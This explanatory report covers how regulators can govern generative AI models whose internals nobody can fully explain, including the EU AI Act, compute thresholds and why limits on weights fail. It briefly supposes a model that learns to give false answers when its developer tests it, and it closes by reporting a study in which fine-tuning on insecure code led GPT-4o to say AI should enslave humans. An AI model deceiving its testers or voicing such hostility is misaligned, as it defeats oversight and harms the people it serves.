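# What regulators can require of generative AI models that nobody can fully explain

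## Background on opaque models and the kinds of rule available

A generative model is software that produces text, images, sound or code on request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on generative models. Companies use these models to answer customers, draft contracts, write software and screen job applicants, and lawmakers increasingly want the firms that build them to be open about what they have built. Nobody, including the builders, can fully explain from a model's inner workings why it gives one answer rather than another, which sets these models apart from most products that governments regulate. Researchers call such models opaque.

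Regulators faced milder versions of this problem long before AI, in meat and chemical plants where inspectors could not see the danger or could not tell each firm how to remove it. The kinds of rule they tried there are roughly the same as those available today.

### How developers make a generative model

An ordinary program is a list of instructions. If a bank's software turns down every loan above a certain sum, a programmer typed in that limit. An inspector can find the line, and a court can order the bank to change it. A machine learning model has no such line. As Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues explained in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022), the developer collects data that represent the problem and fits a mathematical model with many parameters to that data, and a training process sets the parameters' values. People choose the data and the procedure but not the resulting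 values.

Training a model to produce text starts with prediction. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual exercise, in which the developer hides words in a line of text and has the model fill in the blanks, or has it predict the next word from the words before. This is called "self-supervision" because the text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. After each wrong guess, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, to make the right word more likely next time. A model usually has billions of weights, and the procedure repeats over an enormous body of text. When somebody later types a question, the computer combines the weights with the words of the question and calculates a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces each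 word of the reply. Weights and activations together make up the model's internals.

Nobody writes a rule about grammar, chemistry or loans at any point in this process. The reason for training a model this way, according to Wang and colleagues, is that a model able to complete arbitrary sentences must build some internal representation of meaning. They leave open whether "meaning" is the right word, but some representation does form, and it lets the model handle tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. The representation has no labels, and interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals, has recovered only parts of it.

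A model trained only to predict text can continue a passage, but it may not answer questions usefully or decline to help with a crime, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards the kind of answer they preferred. A company has the most control over its model's behaviour during this further training, but it still supplies examples and scores rather than instructions, and the procedure turns these into changes to the model's billions of weights.

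Further training, or fine-tuning, also spreads the work over several companies. Wang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning modifies a working model, so a second firm can do it without knowing how the first built the original, and the first need not know what the second intends. A hospital's chatbot could therefore behave in a way that neither company programmed and that neither can trace to its source.

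### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

A model can be opaque for different reasons, and these have different remedies. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three in *How the machine thinks* (2016). A company or a state may keep an algorithm secret on purpose, the person looking at it may lack the technical training to read it, or the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they run may make it opaque even to experts. Burrell was writing about spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, years before today's chatbots, but her distinction applies to them almost unchanged.

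Disclosure rules can fix secrecy because the developer already has the information. For example, a law can make a developer report which tests it ran before release and what the results were.

Disclosure only partly solves the problem of lack of expertise. A rejected job applicant gains nothing from a file of several billion numbers, and little from a hundred pages of test results. The applicant needs the material translated into ordinary language, or someone competent to read it for them. Public authorities have the same problem, but can partly solve it by paying for expert advice. For instance, a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the EU's enforcers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

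Disclosure cannot overcome opacity that comes from a model's complexity, because the developer has no explanation to disclose. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so the internals are not secret, but outside experts still cannot fully explain how the models behave. Fernández Llorca and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about lawsuits, using thought experiments about accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They assumed the best case for the victim, in which a cooperative defendant discloses the documentation, training data and logs. Even then, they concluded, an expert would struggle to prove that a fault in the system caused the harm.

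In practice the three come mixed together, so a company can use one to excuse another. A firm that would rather not describe its training data can truthfully say that nobody understands these models, even though it has a record of the data and could describe them without understanding the model. Someone drafting a duty should therefore consider whether the developer already has the information or could get it with known methods. That includes what went into the model, which tests the company ran and which failures it saw, but not a full account of why the model produced a particular sentence.

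### Design, performance and management rules

A design rule fixes the means. For example, a building code may prescribe a fire door of a given material and thickness, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. A performance rule, such as a limit on what may leave a factory chimney, fixes the result and lets the factory choose the means. An inspector can check it by measuring the emissions, without studying the factory's design. A management rule requires the firm to work out its own dangers, plan against them and keep records, but fixes neither the means nor the result.

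The standard account of management rules is *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003). It sorts the three kinds of rule by when the government intervenes. Management rules apply while the firm is still planning, design rules (which the paper calls "technology-based") while it acts, and performance rules when its output appears.

Food safety is their clearest case. American meat inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", which is poor at finding microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to write a plan. Each plant lists what could contaminate the food at each stage of its process, identifies the points at which it can remove or reduce each hazard, and sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It then decides how and how often to check, and what to do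 when a reading falls outside the limit, and it keeps records. The plan does not need advance approval. Inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples, and the plant breaks the rule if the plan falls short of the requirements or if it ships contaminated food.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the kind of rule that fits depends on how costly it is for the government to measure the result it cares about, or a close proxy, and on how similar the regulated firms are to one another and over time. Where firms are similar and their technology is stable, the government can find a good method once and prescribe it. Where it can measure results cheaply, it can set a limit and let each firm decide how to meet it. If the firms differ too much and the results are too hard to observe, the regulator is left with management rules.

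Generative models are close to that last position. Wang and colleagues show why they are hard to measure by comparing them with older predictive systems, such as a program that scores loan applicants. That program has one task, so an evaluator can run it on past cases whose outcomes are known, count the errors and publish a figure that another evaluator can reproduce. A generative model has no single task, so evaluators test general abilities, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues call the link between those scores and performance in real use "often quite tenuous". Prompting and fine-tuning can also change the model's behaviour after the test. Some results are still easy enough to check, such as whether an image carries a machine-readable mark, so performance rules remain useful, but they don't cover most of what people worry about.

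When the outcome that matters is hard to measure, a performance rule can sometimes rely on a proxy, something easier to measure that stands in for it. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of carbon dioxide emissions, which a regulator can calculate from a plant's inputs without a detector. Lawmakers have tried using the computing power used to train a model as a proxy for its danger, though computing power is much less closely tied to danger than fuel is to carbon emissions.

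Coglianese and Lazer object to design rules, which prescribe the means, because one prescription will not suit firms that differ or a technology that keeps changing. That objection applies to AI developers too, but opacity adds a problem they did not need to consider. A design rule for a model's internals would fail even if there were only one developer with one model that never changed, because nobody could say which weights the rule should fix. Design rules can still govern things around the model, such as the notice on a chatbot's first screen.

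The theory therefore supports management rules, with two reservations. Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm can generally work out how to reach the public goal more easily than the government can. A meat packer, for example, knows that heat kills bacteria. An AI developer knows far more than any regulator about its own training and testing, but has no comparable knowledge of why training produces the behaviour it does, so the advantage behind management rules is real but smaller. Coglianese and Lazer also describe the benefits of management rules as only potential, since a firm may plan badly or fail to carry out a costly plan. In one of their cases, Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less, but does not require them to follow the plans and does not publish them. A legal duty on AI developers to plan for risks could likewise produce plans that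 developers don't carry out and the public never sees.

Coglianese and Lazer classify a disclosure rule by its purpose. If lawmakers want people to have the information for its own sake, disclosure is the goal, and they still have to choose how to achieve it, for example by prescribing the wording of a label or by requiring that readers end up informed. If they want managers to notice problems they would otherwise ignore, disclosure is a basic management rule. A published safety report can serve either purpose, so it is hard to judge its quality without knowing which one the lawmakers intended.

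### Four audiences

A transparency duty is a legal duty to tell somebody specified facts. What must be disclosed, and when, depends on who receives it. Users, the people who type the questions and read the answers, need only a few facts at the moment of use, such as that they are dealing with a machine.

Affected people are those for whom a system's output has consequences, whether or not they see it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives hiring decisions and applications for public benefits as examples. It is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged. A job applicant does not see a notice on the recruiter's screen, so a duty towards users can leave affected people unprotected.

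Some business customers build products on another company's model, and others use the model in their own operations. The EU AI Act calls the first group "downstream providers" and the second "deployers" ("provider" is its word for a developer). Both groups need to understand the model's capabilities and limits well enough to meet their own legal duties. Regulators need enough information to check what developers have told everyone else. They can also receive trade secrets and security details that would be unwise to publish, so they are the one audience to which a developer can reasonably disclose nearly everything.

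### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The EU AI Act contains the most developed set of such duties. It regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use and has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do a wide range of tasks. That chapter covers large generative models. The Act takes effect in stages, some of which the EU changed in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the date for older models, which comes from a law firm's guide, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

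| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on particular practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people about AI systems and AI-made content; enforcement, including against developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for generating systems already on the market before 2 August 2026; new bans on AI-made sexual deepfakes and child abuse material |
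| 2 August 2027 | General deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Developers of general-purpose models had duties for a year before anyone could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, ask for access to a model and impose fines, although the Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with developers.

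The high-risk duties were delayed largely because the technical standards were not ready. Under the Act, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement, so without standards each firm has to guess what will satisfy the authorities. According to the European Parliament's research service, in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (updated October 2026), the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard and were still developing the rest. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. It points developers of those models to a voluntary code of practice instead, which does not carry the same presumption. The one finished standard covers quality management systems, which a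 firm can document and an inspector can review without knowing how any model works. Coglianese and Lazer's account would lead one to expect this kind of standard first, but a single standard is weak evidence, and committees are slow for many reasons.

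## Choosing what the rule is about

Every rule has an object, which is the thing that it governs and that inspectors check. The object of a speed limit is the car's speed. For generative AI, lawmakers could choose the model, a product that contains it, a particular use, the text or images the model produces, or the company that built it. The choice determines who has to comply and what they have to show, so lawmakers need to make it before they decide how strict to be.

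### The argument for a clear object

The argument that regulation needs a clear object has four premises.

1. A company can obey a rule only if it knows what it has to change.
2. An inspector can enforce the rule only if they can check whether the company changed it.
3. Obeying the rule protects people only if the thing the inspector checks bears on the harm.
4. Nobody can yet point to anything in the internals of a large generative model that meets all of these conditions.

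A rule for such a model therefore has to be about something other than its internals, but lawmakers can still regulate the model.

A speed limit meets the conditions because drivers know how to slow down, police can measure speed, and slower cars kill fewer people. If a rule capped the number of weights in a model, developers would know what to change and inspectors could count the weights, but the cap would do little about fraud, because a small model can write scam emails well. Lawmakers can easily make this mistake with AI, since the features that are easy to count rarely cause the harm.

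Regulators need some knowledge to connect a rule to a harm. Coglianese, co-author of the standard account of management rules, writes that they must understand the problems they want to address and the "causal pathways" that lead to them. In a voice-cloning scam, a scammer uses a short recording of somebody's voice to fake a phone call, and a relative sends money. A regulator can learn this pathway, and intervene at several points along it, without knowing how the model computes the sound.

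"Technology" is a poor object for a rule, even when the technology is fully understood. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, observes that the birth control pill and nuclear power raise very different legal questions, so no single theory can determine whether or how to regulate both. New technologies cause legal problems when they let people do things, make things or form relationships that were not practical before. In vitro fertilisation put an embryo outside the body, and nobody was sure whether the law would treat it as a person, as property or as something else. Railway companies needed to lay track across other people's land, and their trains caused new kinds of accident. Lawyers had to deal with these specific problems, which had little in common.

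Most existing law applies to new technology without difficulty. Bennett Moses gives the example of a Massachusetts court that accepted a typed name at the end of an email as a signature, because earlier courts had accepted typed names on telegrams. Fraud law likewise applies when a model writes the fraudulent letter. Someone drafting a rule for generative models can therefore start by looking for what is new and what existing law does not cover. One candidate is the file of weights, which a thief can copy in full. Another is the relationship between a company and the supplier of a model that neither of them can explain.

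In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Bennett Moses also warns against expecting too much from "technology-neutral" drafting, in which lawmakers describe a result without naming a technique. Such a law can treat existing technologies fairly, but its drafters cannot foresee every later one, and wording loose enough to cover them all would weaken at least some laws. Bennett Moses would rather rely on agencies, courts and law reform bodies to keep the rules up to date. That is a good reason to give somebody the power to revise any number in an AI statute.

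### Medicines and the demand for full understanding

Some people make the stronger claim that nobody can regulate a thing until somebody fully understands it. Legal scholars have defended milder positions. *Regulation of Inchoate Technologies* (2010) argues that technologies still taking shape should be regulated differently and "probably less". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues for legal restraint on the grounds that technological forecasts are unreliable and that early laws invite biased enforcement and capture by industry. But both arguments are about predicting where a technology will go, which can be hard even when engineers understand every part of it.

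Medicines are the clearest counterexample to the stronger claim. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and its US label still describes the mechanism as unknown. Regulators approve such drugs based on trial results, and nobody has to explain how the drugs work. The manufacturer gives the drug to one group of patients at a stated dose, gives another group a placebo or an existing treatment, and compares how the two groups fare. The manufacturer knows what it has to do, the regulator can check the data, and the trial measures patients' health directly.

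The comparison holds well for a generative model used for one task. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to sort incoming patients by urgency. The hospital can run the chatbot alongside its nurses on several thousand cases, without letting the chatbot decide anything, and then check which patients turned out to be seriously ill. If the results are good, a regulator could approve that version of the model, with those instructions, for that task, even if nobody can explain how its weights work.

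The comparison with drug approval mostly fails for a model that people can use for almost anything. A drug regulator approves a treatment for a named condition, so it is clear what the trial should measure, but a general-purpose model has no such condition. Doctors do prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes, but they are trained to make that decision, and a single drug has a limited range of effects in the body. Some users also work hard to get around a model's safeguards, whereas patients don't try to make their medicine malfunction.

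The product also keeps changing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a manufacturer usually cannot make a drug riskier once it is on the market. An AI developer can update a model overnight, and its customers can fine-tune it or connect it to new tools. A trial can therefore replace an explanation only after somebody has fixed the system's purpose and components.

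### Five possible objects

The table compares the five candidates. "Deployed system" means the model together with its instructions, tools and safeguards, as a customer meets it.

| Object | What a rule about it catches | What it misses | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Abilities and flaws that every product built on it inherits | Danger that later tools, data or computing power add | The developer |
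| Deployed system | The combination that people actually use | Models that a developer uses only in-house | The company that builds or runs the system |
| Use | Harm in a known setting, such as hiring | Uses nobody foresaw, and dangers that come before any use | Mainly the deployer |
| Output | Harmful content, whichever model made it | Patterns that appear only across many outputs, and theft of the model | Whoever generates or publishes the content, or runs the system |
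| Company | Security, staffing, testing and in-house use of models | Small firms, and people who modify downloaded models | The company and its managers |

Outputs are the easiest of the five to inspect, since anyone can examine a deepfake or check whether a label is missing. But an inspector can learn little from one rejected job application about whether a system discriminates. They would need to see hundreds, with details of the applicants.

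One advantage of a rule about deployed systems is that each system has a definite configuration that someone can test. A Knight Institute essay, *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues for regulating the "AI system" because attention to the technical details of computational tools is too narrow. But there are a great many systems, and most add little to what the model could already do. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose concentrating on the minority that add a lot. Their example is Google's Big Sleep, a language model connected to a code browser and a debugger, which found a previously unknown software vulnerability. They acknowledge that identifying these systems would be difficult.

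### The case for regulating uses

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper on predictive and generative AI, gives the fullest argument against making rules about the model itself. Older predictive programs varied in design but mostly did the same kind of job, helping somebody make a decision about a person. Lawmakers could therefore place similar requirements, such as notice, an explanation and a check for bias, on programs for hiring, credit and housing.

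A generative model can do that job too, but it can also write a children's story, draft a contract or write software. The story raises questions about artists' rights and suitability for children, the contract about invented facts and confidentiality, and the software about security holes. Wang and colleagues argue that no single regulatory aim covers all of these. The uses share only technical features, such as the model's size and the computing power behind it, so a rule about the model ends up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

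A New Mexico bill, HB 60, covers generative models but copies a duty meant for older programs. It would require developers to disclose the "factors in the data" that produced an output. The developer of a loan-scoring program can list its factors, such as income and past defaults, but the developer of a large language model has no such list and would not know what to disclose.

Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, reached a similar view while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. Under the draft that the EU's governments had adopted in December 2022, a general-purpose system would face the full high-risk duties if anyone might use it for a high-risk purpose. The developer could avoid these duties only by ruling out every such purpose publicly and in good faith. Since people might use a chatbot for almost anything, its developer would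 have had to describe and reduce the risks of every high-risk use it could imagine. Hacker and colleagues called this requirement "both prohibitive and unnecessary".

As examples of ordinary use, Hacker and colleagues describe a sportswear company that designs clothes with a fine-tuned model and a parent who asks a chatbot for a funny birthday invitation. Neither needs the precautions that a hospital needs when it sends patients letters about their treatment. Hacker and colleagues would therefore put most duties on high-risk applications and on the companies that deploy and use them. The exception is discrimination law, which they would also apply to developers, because bias can enter through the training data, which the developer chose.

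A law that regulates uses can still be very broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to work, insurance, banking and similar things. Because the bill defined "decision" broadly, a company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, since the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The critics who read the bill this way accept that a court might have found that reading absurd, but the company would have had to risk the court accepting it.

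A more basic difficulty is that some dangers arise before anyone uses the model for a particular purpose. Suppose a model learns during training to give false answers when its developer tests it. A hospital that buys the model a year later is unlikely to notice, and a rule that binds the hospital comes too late. A thief could also steal the weights before release, or the developer could use the model in-house to trade on financial markets or to train its successor. Rules for high-risk uses don't cover theft, and they would cover in-house work only if lawmakers had listed it.

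Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, separates regulating how AI is applied from regulating the development of ever more capable AI. Koonin considers the first broadly feasible and already under way, but thinks the second is much harder because compliance is difficult to verify. The distinction is useful even to someone less pessimistic about enforcement. Wang and colleagues and Hacker and colleagues have the stronger argument on harms that depend on the setting, such as unfair hiring. Their position is weaker on dangers that the model brings to every setting, or that occur entirely within the developer's own operations.

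### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would address those dangers by regulating the company itself. American law already does this for banks and insurers, whose products change quickly and whose safety depends on how the whole firm behaves. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They think a developer of advanced AI is much more like a bank than a drug manufacturer.

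Some of their examples involve no fault in any model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or fail to vet an employee who later sabotages its safety systems. In another example, a company has a highly capable model with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. Each model might pass a test on its own, but the danger comes from using them together, and only a rule about the company's conduct would cover that.

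Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law regulating companies rather than models could apply to any firm that spends more than a set amount, such as $1 billion a year, on research and development of general-purpose AI. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier, and expect the list of companies to change much more slowly than the list of models. Accountants can also measure spending without understanding machine learning.

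Spending is still a proxy for danger, and a small company could release a dangerous model. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, which such a law would cover, add that company-based rules work poorly for open-weight models, because no single company controls what people do with the weights once thousands have downloaded them. Licensing could protect large firms from new competitors, and internal safety procedures could turn into form-filling.

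A law that regulates the company still has to name particular procedures, such as a security plan, a test before release or a channel for employees to report concerns, because an inspector can't check a general duty to "be careful." Company-based regulation therefore still relies on management rules, which depend on whether the firm carries out its plan.

US states have started to pass laws of this general kind. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, counts three states that require developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the main frontier AI regimes agree on most of the duties but differ on what to govern. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, bases its duties on both the model and the company. It covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for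 those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Training compute as a proxy

That number of operations is called training compute. It is the total number of calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, that computers carry out to train a model. For today's language models, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is there because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

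The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion, or 9 × 10²⁴, operations, which is below the threshold. Increasing the training data to 17 trillion tokens raises the estimate to 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above it.

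The two models would probably behave almost identically. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to report estimated training compute to two significant figures, so the larger one would be reported as 1.0 × 10²⁵, exactly the threshold. A model half the size trained on twice as many tokens would get the same figure.

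The Commission acknowledges that compute is an "imperfect proxy", but wanted a criterion that companies could easily check. A developer has to reserve computers before a large training run, so it can tell in advance whether it will exceed the threshold. The Act requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will, which may be before training has finished and so before anyone could test the finished model.

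Caputo (2025) describes two further advantages. Regulators can track which companies are buying the necessary resources, and they can use "scaling laws", the measured relationship between compute and performance, to roughly predict what a new model will be able to do. A high threshold also puts the burden on a few large companies that can afford it.

In the EU, a developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The developer has the burden of proof, cannot rely on safeguards it has added, and must keep meeting its duties while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

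The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. A program that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, even at 10²⁴ operations, because it does one narrow job. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the 10²³ threshold, and another 126 that might be.

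### When another company modifies the model

The Commission generally treats a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For the model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁴. By the same formula, the second company would have to train all 100 billion parameters on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed it. A fairly large fine-tuning job of 1 billion tokens would use 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/5,000 of the threshold.

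Most companies that fine-tune a model will therefore never come near the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, even those that cross it have duties only for the modification, so a small firm doesn't have to document a training run it had no part in. But a modest amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so computing power is a poor guide to how much a modification matters.

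The guideline also treats the same training differently depending on who does it. Suppose the original developer trains its 15-trillion-token model on another 2 trillion tokens. The Commission counts this as part of the same model's life, so the total rises to 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations and crosses the systemic-risk threshold. If another company did the same training, it would add 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, well under one-third of the original, so it would not count as a provider.

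If a company doesn't know how much compute the original model took, the law firm Freshfields explains, it should use a threshold of one-third of 10²⁵ if the original has systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ if it does not. In the example, the original is below the systemic-risk line, so a company without the figure would face a threshold of about 3.3 × 10²², about 90 times lower than if it knew the figure. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore leave its customers with duties they would otherwise have avoided. All of this is the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one.

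### How the proxy goes wrong

A compute threshold works best when training compute largely determines what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this stopped being a safe assumption in 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, that outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train o1-mini, so outsiders can't tell whether the model would have crossed the EU's lower threshold.

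A smaller model can also make up some of the difference by using more computing power when it answers. Goemans and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers had Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with about 4 billion parameters, repeatedly combine its own attempts at a problem. With this method, it performed about as well as larger models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Training a model of that size, even on 36 trillion tokens, would take only about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. The extra computing used to answer does not count towards that total.

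Tools and special data can have a similar effect. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. They accept the main objection to their argument, that the underlying model still limits what such additions can achieve. Big Sleep, for example, relied on a model at or near the frontier. But they reply that as cheap models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the best results still require the largest models. Both points can be true, and together they suggest that compute is more useful for identifying the leading developers than for ruling out danger from everyone else.

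Deciding which computing to count is harder than the formula suggests. Developers often use one model to write training material for another, and it is not obvious whether the total should include that computing. Training runs also fail and restart, and a company might count the wasted work or leave it out. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) noted that no standard method existed for deciding which activities to include. The Commission has since published instructions for the EU, but another government could make different choices, so the same model might exceed the threshold in one place but not in another.

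Wang and colleagues warn that a fixed compute threshold can also catch harmless systems, such as climate models. The Commission has largely avoided that problem by considering what a model does as well as its compute. Keeping the threshold at the frontier is harder as computing gets cheaper. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that "today's frontier is tomorrow's old news". The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new Act, but it has to decide when and by how much.

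Companies can also redesign a product to escape a technical definition. Wang and colleagues describe how EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may carry comparable or greater risks. An AI developer could similarly stop training just below 10²⁵ operations and use the computation it saved to let the model work longer on each answer.

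Lawmakers could drop the proxy and name the dangerous abilities directly. According to a review of his work, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas favours focusing on capabilities over banning techniques, because techniques often have both good and bad uses or don't correspond to identifiable harms. But somebody has to find the dangerous abilities first. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if the law applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for such properties. A compute threshold at least applies whether or not the developer has looked.

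Wang and colleagues argue that a technical proxy is justified only if a rule about uses or consequences is impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harm. Help with making a biological weapon could meet these conditions, because punishing the use afterwards would be too late. Unfair hiring does not meet them, because a rule can address the employer directly. The balance also depends on the duty that the threshold triggers. If a developer just over the threshold has to publish its test results, a mistaken classification creates some extra work, but if the developer needs a licence to release the model, the same mistake could keep a harmless product off the market.

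## Trying to write a rule about a model's internals

The argument for a clear object depends on the claim that nobody can yet identify anything inside a large model that a developer could change, an inspector could check and a law could usefully limit. The most direct way to test that claim is to try to write a rule about a model's internals.

Rules about internals can work. A drink-driving limit governs what is inside a driver's body. Chemists can define alcohol, two breath tests give about the same reading, crashes become more likely as the reading rises, drivers can't easily fake a low one, and the same limit works for every driver year after year. Police enforce it without a theory of how the brain steers a car. A rule about a model's internals would have to pass the same five tests:

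1. The law can define the property.
2. Two competent inspectors who measure it separately get the same answer.
3. The threshold marks a real change in the risk of harm.
4. A developer cannot meet the rule cheaply while leaving the danger in place.
5. The rule still works after the developer updates the model.

The table shows how well four candidate rules work. A duty to use only explainable models has two rows because its result depends on what the model is for.

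| Candidate rule | Definable? | Do inspectors agree? | Tied to harm? | Hard to game? | Survives updates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on weights | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Required architecture | Yes | Yes | Barely | Partly | Until designs change |
| Ban on a "deception" signal | Not yet | Not reliably | Unproven | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Explainable models only, for one task | Yes, task by task | Mostly | Indirectly | Partly | Yes, with retesting |
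| Explainable models only, for open-ended generation | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Limits on weights

Weights are numbers in a file, so a law can define them exactly and any two inspectors will read the same values. But the values mean very little on their own.

A toy network might turn one number into another using three hidden units, which are small calculations between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies the input by an incoming weight, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and then multiplies by an outgoing weight. The network's output is the sum of the three results.

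| Unit | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 4 |

For an input of 2, unit A contributes 2 × 2 = 4 and unit B contributes 6 × 1 = 6. Unit C gets −2, replaces it with zero and contributes nothing, so the output is 10. The file could also list the units as B, A, C. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, and each gives a different weight file. All six files produce the same output for every input, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

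Suppose a regulator forbids any incoming weight above 2 in the first position. The file that starts with A passes and the file that starts with B fails, although no user could tell the two networks apart. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many ways to change a network's weights without changing its behaviour. According to *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026), a layer of M units can be ordered in M! ways, so a layer of ten has 3,628,800 possible orders.

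The regulator could ignore position and cap every weight at 3. Unit C breaks that rule because its outgoing weight is 4. But the developer can double C's incoming weight to −2 and halve its outgoing weight to 2. For an input of −1, C used to contribute 1 × 4 and now contributes 2 × 2, which is also 4. Its contribution is unchanged for every other input too, so the network now meets the cap and behaves exactly as before. Similar changes are possible in transformers, the design behind most language models. Zhao and colleagues show that a developer can change one weight matrix in a transformer's attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another, and cancel the effect by changing another matrix to match.

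A regulator might put every file into a standard order and scale before inspecting it. That would deal with the toy example, but *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) notes that researchers don't know when reordering and rescaling are the only changes to the weights that leave a network's function the same. Networks trained on the same data from different starting points also end up with very different weights while computing similar functions, though some of that difference may disappear once the units are in matching order. Even with a perfect standard form, an inspector could only tell whether two files were equivalent, not whether either was dangerous. Exact weights are still useful as a fingerprint for checking that a company is running the model that was tested.

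### Small changes with wide effects

The converse problem is worse for a regulator, because a small amount of further training can change a model's behaviour well beyond the task it was trained on. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave such answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. A fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time.

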